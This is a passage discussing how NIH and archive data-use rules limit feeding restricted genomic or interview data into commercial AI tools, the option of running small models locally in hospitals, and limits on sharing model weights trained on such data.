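NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) warns that entering controlled-access data into a public AI tool breaks the rule against passing the data on. The notice covers genomic data and the records that go with them, and a team may have separate written approval, so it doesn't settle what is allowed for interview transcripts. But the archive's agreement forbids giving the data to any organisation not named in the application, so a team that wants to use a commercial model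 should ask the archive first.

Running a model locally lowers accuracy, but perhaps not by much. The best small model that Zhu and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3n E4B, was right for 77 percent of visits and needed about 21 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single good graphics card provides. A hospital could run it without sending any patient's words outside the building.

Teams that train a language model on restricted interviews may not be able to share it. The same NIH notice treats the weights of a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data as a form of those data. Approved users may share the weights only with other approved users and must delete them when the project ends. If the NIMH archive applies the same rule to transcripts, a team could publish its model's accuracy on AMP-SCZ but not the model itself, and a hospital outside the agreement couldn't test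 the model on its own patients.
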